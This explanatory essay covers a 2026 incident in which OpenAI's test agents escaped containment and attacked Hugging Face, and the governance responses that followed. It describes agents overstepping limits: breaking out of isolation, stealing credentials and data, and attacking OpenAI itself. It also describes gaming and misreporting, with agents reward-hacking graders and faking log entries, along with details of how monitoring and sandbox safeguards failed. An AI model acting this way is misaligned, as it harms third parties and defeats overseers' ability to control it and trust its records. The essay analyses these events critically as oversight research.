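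California's frontier AI law now gives developers' safety frameworks some legal weight. A large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke this law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about what OpenAI's rules meant, and the group argued that if they were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

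Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said the law requires companies, at a minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. A company can change its plan, as Anthropic did. The fines are tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more. Penalising companies for breaking their plans also gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break.

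## Was the 2026 OpenAI agent incident a failure of the AI or of the company?

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models during internal tests. The models were working as agents, which means they could run commands and pursue a task for days without a person directing each step. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but the company had never planned to release the one most involved.

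OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Many of them got around these limits, cooperated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took login credentials, private data and source code. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

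The agents were plainly misaligned. Their instructions were to break into a particular program through one specific weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that most were trying to learn how the scoring software worked in order to fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, the software never made the check they were trying to defeat, so those answers would have passed anyway.

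But OpenAI did not blame the AI's behaviour alone. According to Scientific American, it said in July that it needed to improve its protections during tests and its monitoring, as well as its models' alignment.

### How OpenAI set up the tests

OpenAI had deliberately switched off several safeguards. Its public products use filters to block dangerous hacking requests and give the models standing instructions to stay within bounds. In its coding tool, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests without its usual filters to measure the most the models could do. This is a reasonable aim, since criminals who obtained a model would also try to remove its restraints. But it meant that protecting outsiders depended almost entirely on the isolated environment.

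That environment had a weak point. Agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave many of them the same login to an internal service that supplied it. The agents used the service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

The test also encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and METR reports that the test's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

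The research model behind most of the attack had learned to cheat during training. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. Researchers call this reward hacking. After the attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found that this kind of cheating and attempts to exploit the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that did this, but people had built the rewards that produced it, as they had with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

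OpenAI had a system for catching such behaviour by reading models' "chain of thought", the text in which they reason before acting. But it had mainly used the system to monitor its staff's coding agents, rather than research tests. OpenAI says that if the system's current version had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

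### Warnings before the attack

Staff and automated alarms had detected parts of the problem several times. The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the 7 July approval, which is taken from METR's.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test, where agents were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
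| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software service | They took the service offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests |

Shortly after midnight on 8 July, Universal Time, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

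The response on 5 and 6 July was competent in a narrow sense. Staff removed the shared login from new tests and told the software's maker about the flaw, but they repaired the service without dealing with the models that had broken it. The *Columbia* disaster investigators criticised NASA for a similar habit of treating each incident as a separate maintenance problem.

OpenAI also says that the message board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the outage. But the responders on 27 June had already found agents using a message board, so one group at OpenAI had information that the people in charge of the response lacked a week later. This would have been a governance failure even if the attack had never happened.

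It is harder to say why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test, which would be an early form of the normalisation of deviance. Or they may have doubted their authority to stop expensive research. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, criticises the report for omitting employees' reasoning. Without that information, outsiders can't distinguish a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

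OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its agents were responsible.

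By then agents were also attacking OpenAI. An alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, a detail Axios also reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who could have stopped the tests?

At least two groups had a chance to prevent the attack: the on-call staff who considered stopping the test on 27 June, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July. Neither OpenAI nor METR names the people involved. OpenAI could have stopped the test. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, another online commentary, praises the company for taking a different misaligned model offline while it built new safeguards.

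OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing tests and isolating systems, which suggests that they had been unclear. It also now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers' uncertainty became a reason to go ahead.

The board's role is less clear. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and the repairs. It doesn't say whether either body heard about the events of June and early July before the tests resumed. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which was poorly suited to overseeing a model that nobody meant to release.

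### What the outside inquiry could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

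METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July onwards. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and responded. Outsiders therefore examined the AI's part in the incident closely, but the best evidence about the company's part is still OpenAI's own report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

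OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed beyond what the text discloses. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing choices were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, although it stands by its conclusions.

Another limitation was the amount of material, most of which the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. In six days, the investigators established that hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack they recognised as out of bounds, but there wasn't time for people to check every account of what individual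 agents did.

### California's complaint

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company and the foundation that controls it. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames people. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

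Some experts also dislike the word "rogue". "Was this really running amok? No," the security specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing suggests they had turned against people. But a system can be misaligned without rebelling, and these agents knowingly went far beyond what they had been told to do. Bonta's account is more persuasive as an addition to the misalignment explanation than as a replacement for it.

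OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the claim about foreseeability. By 5 July, its staff knew that an earlier round of the same test had ended with an intruder in control of an internal service, so they could easily have imagined another escape. It was harder to predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company, but staff could expect some harm from leaving a known weakness unfixed, even without knowing who would be harmed. The separate allegation that OpenAI misled the public depends on what it promised and what its leaders knew at the time.

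*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents".

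This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. Eighty agents looking up an answer on a forbidden website would be different from eighty attacks on other companies. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, and OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after July. The state says it lacks the details because OpenAI thwarted its investigation, allegedly by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

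Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay people and organisations that lost money, and pay up to $2,500 per violation. He relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older and broader than the state's new frontier AI law.

### "Every major AI lab"

In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. The company pointed to its technical report, METR's inquiry and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

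There is some evidence that other companies have the same problem. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If this happens at careful and careless companies alike, part of the risk is structural and would remain even if OpenAI replaced its managers.

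But the fact that other companies had the same problem doesn't excuse OpenAI's decisions. The advice to let the June test continue and the approval of the July restart came from within OpenAI. A company that knows a danger is common also has less excuse for being surprised by it, although Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures only after the attack, so these don't show what OpenAI should have known beforehand. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each company's agents broke out and what staff did when they found out, and no company has published that.

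### Three dismissals

On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

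The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

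Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including how it trains its models, and its agreement with METR let it decide which non-public details METR could publish. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to make the company safer. But OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether they broke an important rule or the rule was an excuse.

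The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If Korbak's account is accurate, a researcher assigned to speak to an outside investigator could lose his job over how he did it without learning exactly what he did wrong. His former colleagues may sensibly decide to say less, whatever protection whistleblower law might give them. That would harm inquiries like METR's, which depend on staff answering questions freely and pointing investigators to the right records. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company could limit the damage by telling staff precisely what they may share with an outside evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

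There is no evidence yet of how many people at OpenAI have become more cautious. Overseers depend on employees for information, and those employees may fear retaliation if they talk, as with the executives who complained about Sam Altman in 2023.

### The same agents under better supervision

The simplest way for OpenAI to supervise the same agents more carefully would have been to leave the tests switched off on 7 July. That would almost certainly have prevented this particular attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched from that day onwards. OpenAI needed no scientific advance to do this. Stopping the June test would have helped only if the company had also held back the later ones.

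Better monitoring is a weaker version of the same remedy. OpenAI claims that its current system would have given more than a day's warning. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and breaking in, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this attack, so it knew what to look for. The agents also learned to fake parts of the record. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small and apparently experimental. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which may be different from the records METR examined.

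An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. A day's warning would have been ample if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, but it would have made no difference if they had responded as they did on 27 June.

Supervision might have helped OpenAI contain the agents in July, but it would not have changed the agents themselves. They might have behaved the same way later, using a gap in containment that nobody had found.

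### Better-behaved agents under the same supervision

Now suppose OpenAI had supervised the agents just as poorly, but they had stayed within the limits of their task. The attack would not have happened then either, because the agents would have given up on the impossible tasks and left Hugging Face alone. Both causes were necessary, as they were for some of the catastrophes in the earlier worked example.

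Agents that behaved only somewhat better would have been less reassuring. After the attack, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its products could cut their tendency to break into systems during this kind of test more than a hundredfold. As a very rough estimate, a hundredfold cut would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might have failed, since METR thinks the group achieved things that one agent could not have done alone. But a single agent, drawing on requests and ideas from others, found both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems.

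Some agents occasionally showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, which it regarded as social engineering. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. One of these noted that there was no user to tell. Even a conscientious agent would have needed both a way to raise the alarm and someone willing to act on it, since a working alarm alone had not been enough in June.

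The hundredfold result also makes the two causes harder to separate. It came from changing the instructions and software around the models, without retraining them, so some of the bad behaviour depended on how OpenAI had chosen to run the test. But the experiments were preliminary, and nobody has shown that such changes would work among thousands of agents that had already found each other. The underlying tendency to cheat came from training, and OpenAI says every current frontier model has it to some degree. OpenAI could probably have had better-behaved agents in July, but there is little evidence that it or anyone else knew how to make agents behave well enough to be safe under the supervision in place at the time.

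## What would make safety depend less on a few people's judgement?

Until developers can make AI systems behave reliably, safety depends on the people who supervise those systems. In the summer of 2026, a few OpenAI staff decided whether a dangerous test should continue. Other industries try to give several people, including some outside the company, enough information and power to correct such a decision.

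An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A tester at an AI company gives a new model 200 long programming jobs, and in 6 of them the model switches off the software that records its actions. The executive in charge of the launch thinks the trials were unrealistic and wants to release the model in a week, as planned. The executive could be right, so a good check has to do more than favour whoever is most worried.

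### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this structure to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the model and must also manage its risks. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

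The tester and the executive both belong to the first line, so without the other lines, the more senior of them would win. A chief risk officer in the second line could have someone repeat the trials under more realistic conditions and check the company's safety framework for its rules on models that evade monitoring. If the executive still insisted, the risk officer could go to the board's risk committee. Internal audit would then help the board decide how far to trust what it hears. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the chief auditor reports whether the method of measuring them is sound.

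This arrangement is aimed at the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they depended on a chief executive they didn't trust. Schuett says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in that case. Auditors could have told the directors whether models were going through the required safety reviews, but much less about whether Sam Altman set his executives against each other.

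There is little evidence that the three lines work. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The model has not prevented corporate scandals and crises, although some companies may have applied it badly. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units thought their risks had fallen more than managers of other units thought theirs had. Other studies link internal audit to better detection of fraud. But managers' impressions are a weak measure of risk, and auditors have much more experience of fraud than of dangerous AI.

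A common criticism is that each line may relax because it expects another to catch the problem. The lines may also all miss the same problem. Suppose each would stop a mistaken launch 60% of the time. If all three judge independently, only about 6% of mistaken launches get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they all rely on a summary by the executive's staff that omits the tester's finding 30% of the time, and none would stop the launch without that finding, about 34% get through. A fourth line reading the same summary would reduce this only to 32%. Giving one of the existing lines direct access to the test results would help far more.

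### What internal auditors would do

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the work in five stages.

1. The auditors study the company's strategy, board papers, safety framework and public promises.
2. They list the main risks and rate each by likelihood and impact. In a sample list, the theft of a model by a foreign state scores 15, and a test that misses a dangerous ability scores 10.
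3. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and mark every point where some control is supposed to stop it. Each of these controls is something they can audit.
4. The chief auditor proposes a plan for the coming year, and the board approves it. A sample plan gives 100 days to the tests for hacking ability, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers and 80 to the company's response to incidents.
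5. The auditors check whether each control is well designed and whether staff use it in practice. They report problems to management and the board, with a person responsible for each, and later check that someone has fixed them.

The decision to release a model is one of the controls the auditors would find in the third stage. To audit it, they could go through the records of the last few launches and record how often someone overrode a tester's finding, who did so, what reasons they gave and whether the board heard about it. At NASA, an audit like this could have uncovered the six launch waivers that Lawrence Mulloy's superiors didn't know about, without the auditors needing to know more about O-rings than the engineers did.

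Audits are slow, however. High-risk areas normally get one a year. Even a rapid, unplanned review takes six to eight weeks, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. Unless the board postponed next week's launch, the auditors could not finish a review in time, and their work would mostly improve later launches. Automated checks could act sooner, for example by alerting the auditors whenever someone closes a serious finding without a second signature, but someone would then have to check that software.

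The company must also decide whether its auditors should be employees or an outside firm. Employees know how the company works and can keep its secrets, but people outside it may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. A young company can also start with outside auditors, as the British bank Monzo did before moving most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

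Showing auditors an organisation chart carries little risk for the company, but giving them access to the model itself could help someone steal it. Supervised rooms and time limits reduce that risk. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Interviews and incident records are particularly important, because without them an auditor can confirm that a procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left a known software flaw unrepaired and hackers stole data through it.

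Schuett warns that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. The board must also be able to act on what auditors report. At Meta, alarming findings would go to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can vote out.

Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already calls for them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Developers can decide whether internal auditors do the assessment.

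### Employees who report a danger

If the executive overrules the risk officer and the board never hears about it, the tester still knows, but whether they tell anyone may depend on what they would lose by it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

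California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers some protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response, and update the board every quarter. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

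Whether the tester could safely report the launch would depend on how the company had written its framework. If it promised not to release a model that evades monitoring, the launch would break the law and the tester could safely report it. If it promised only to "consider" such findings, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Six trials in 200 don't show how many people the model might hurt. Vague frameworks therefore protect companies from employees' reports as well as from fines.

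The law has other gaps. The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although companies often hire them to test models. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000. LawAI also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger if no law has been broken, so the tester might reach an official who believes the warning but can't delay the launch. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nonetheless welcomes the requirement that companies display employees' rights in the workplace.

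Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would cover contractors. The original bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

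Whistleblowers can be wrong, and if any one of hundreds of employees may publish what they know, the unilateralist's curse applies to them too. Reporting to an official is safer than publishing because the official can check the claim first. Legal protection works poorly when an employer and a former employee disagree about why the employee lost their job, as OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed do.

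### Investigating incidents like air accidents

If the model went on sale, switched off its logs at a customer's office and deleted medical records, the company would normally investigate itself and decide how much to publish. After an American air crash, by contrast, the NTSB investigates even if the airline objects. It can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its conclusions about the cause. Its report on the Uber crash covered the software, the company's staffing and Arizona's weak oversight. In general, nobody can use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to be guarded.

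METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents had far narrower terms, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings. One commenter on the report praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for these terms, and suggested that the law should require access like the NTSB's after serious enough incidents.

In July, METR had called for companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly defies its developers or users, and for outsiders to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access outside investigators would need: to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they might have a model retrained without part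 of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

Outside investigators would have plenty of incidents to study. In May 2026 METR documented 44 in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of near misses, which are much more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, but reporting doesn't guarantee an outside investigation.

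The main limitation is that investigators usually arrive after the harm, and the NTSB can only recommend changes. Investigators explained the loss of *Challenger* thoroughly, and NASA still repeated many of the same mistakes with *Columbia*. But an executive who knew that an independent agency might read the file on those 200 trials would have a good reason to write down why the trials didn't matter, and some executives would find that they couldn't.

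### Making the company pay

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, so it has a financial reason to be careful even if no official is watching. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed a draft law in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Lawsuits work best for harms that are fairly common and that a company can afford to compensate. If the new model deleted customers' files, the customers could show what they had lost, and the company would take more care next time.

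Liability works less well for catastrophes, even if courts never make a mistake. Suppose delaying a launch by three months would cost the company $3 billion and remove a 1% chance of a disaster causing $1 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile for society, because it avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from the disaster is only $2 billion. If it cared only about money, it would launch without the delay. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers can also go bankrupt.

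### Licences and the bills in Congress

A licensing system is meant to prevent harm by requiring companies to get government approval before they release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows the main differences.

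| Proposal | Sponsors named | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allows limits on how fast AI's abilities grow |

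Under the MONITOR Act, the executive would have to convince an official as well as the tester. This would help only if the company had to hand over every relevant test result. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator based at the company might hear about the problem from the tester. But that evaluator might come to share the company's outlook, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Boeing's regulator shows how both approaches can fail. It relied on Boeing employees for much of its safety analysis, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers.

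None of the three is law or close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over the majority in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

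The White House has moved faster on audits, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. But auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than companies.

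Companies are trying to shape these laws too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic knows more about its models than any legislator does, so lawmakers would be foolish to ignore it, but it also has a lot of money at stake in what they decide.

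### Agreeing to slow down

The executive may privately agree with the tester but fear that a rival will launch first. In the race model, all the companies could gain by agreeing not to cut safety. Such an agreement matters in practice because Anthropic has said that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers usually lose from such deals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to grant a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

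Plaintiffs in such cases normally have to show that competitors agreed on something, and similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting their competitors. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since a broad exemption would let a few dominant companies delay cheaper products and justify the delay on safety grounds.

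A narrow agreement would be easier to defend. Companies might promise not to release any model that disables its own logs until they know why it does so. Each would still need a way to check that the others were keeping the promise, and developers that hadn't signed could still release such models. If Congress imposed a limit on all US developers, they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal, which would avoid the antitrust problem, but the law would not bind developers abroad.

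### When checks become paperwork

All of these checks produce documents, and a company can start to treat the documents as the goal. The executive might tick a box marked "findings reviewed" without reading the tester's report. Schuett expects this pressure to be strongest when a safety framework calls for a pause, because pausing is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

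Part of the remedy is to ask for evidence instead of signatures, as the US Navy does for parts that keep water out of its submarines. The company could require a repeat of the 200 trials, under conditions the tester and the executive had both accepted in advance, before anyone closed the finding. Repeating them would take a few days and might well show that the executive was right.

Evidence helps less when nobody knows what to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that companies fail to handle despite general agreement on what to do from problems on which there is no scientific consensus. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but can't settle whether the test would detect a deceptive model. A clean audit could then reassure a board that should be worried. Auditors can reduce this danger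 by stating what they couldn't judge.

A careful company may also lose business to a careless one, but some checks are much more expensive than others. A company can add an anonymous reporting channel or require a second signature at very little expense, without waiting for its rivals. A pause of several months is far more expensive, and it may achieve little if a rival simply takes the company's place. Haste can be expensive too. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors punish faults they can see, and they are much less likely to reward a company for delaying a launch over something that happened in 6 of 200 private trials.

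### When governments are wrong

Governments can be too lenient, as when American regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. They can also use their power over a company for purposes other than safety. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after the company refused to drop these exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage.

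Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked these measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither decision was a final ruling.

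The defence department had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and many people would object to a private supplier deciding which lawful things the armed forces may do. But the department could have bought its AI elsewhere without labelling Anthropic a security risk. If Judge Lin read the evidence correctly, officials punished a critic with a power meant for protecting the country.

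A licensing system would give officials a stronger version of that power, since they could refuse to approve a company's next model because of an unrelated quarrel. They could also approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, so a law that leaves licensing decisions to them may just move the problem from one small group to another.

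Congress could limit this danger by writing the grounds for refusing a licence into law, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Judge Lin ruled quickly, about two and a half weeks after Anthropic sued, but even that is a long wait for a company with a launch planned. Keeping the regulator separate from the agencies that buy AI would also help. All three federal proposals would place it in the Commerce Department, which is outside the armed forces but still under the president.
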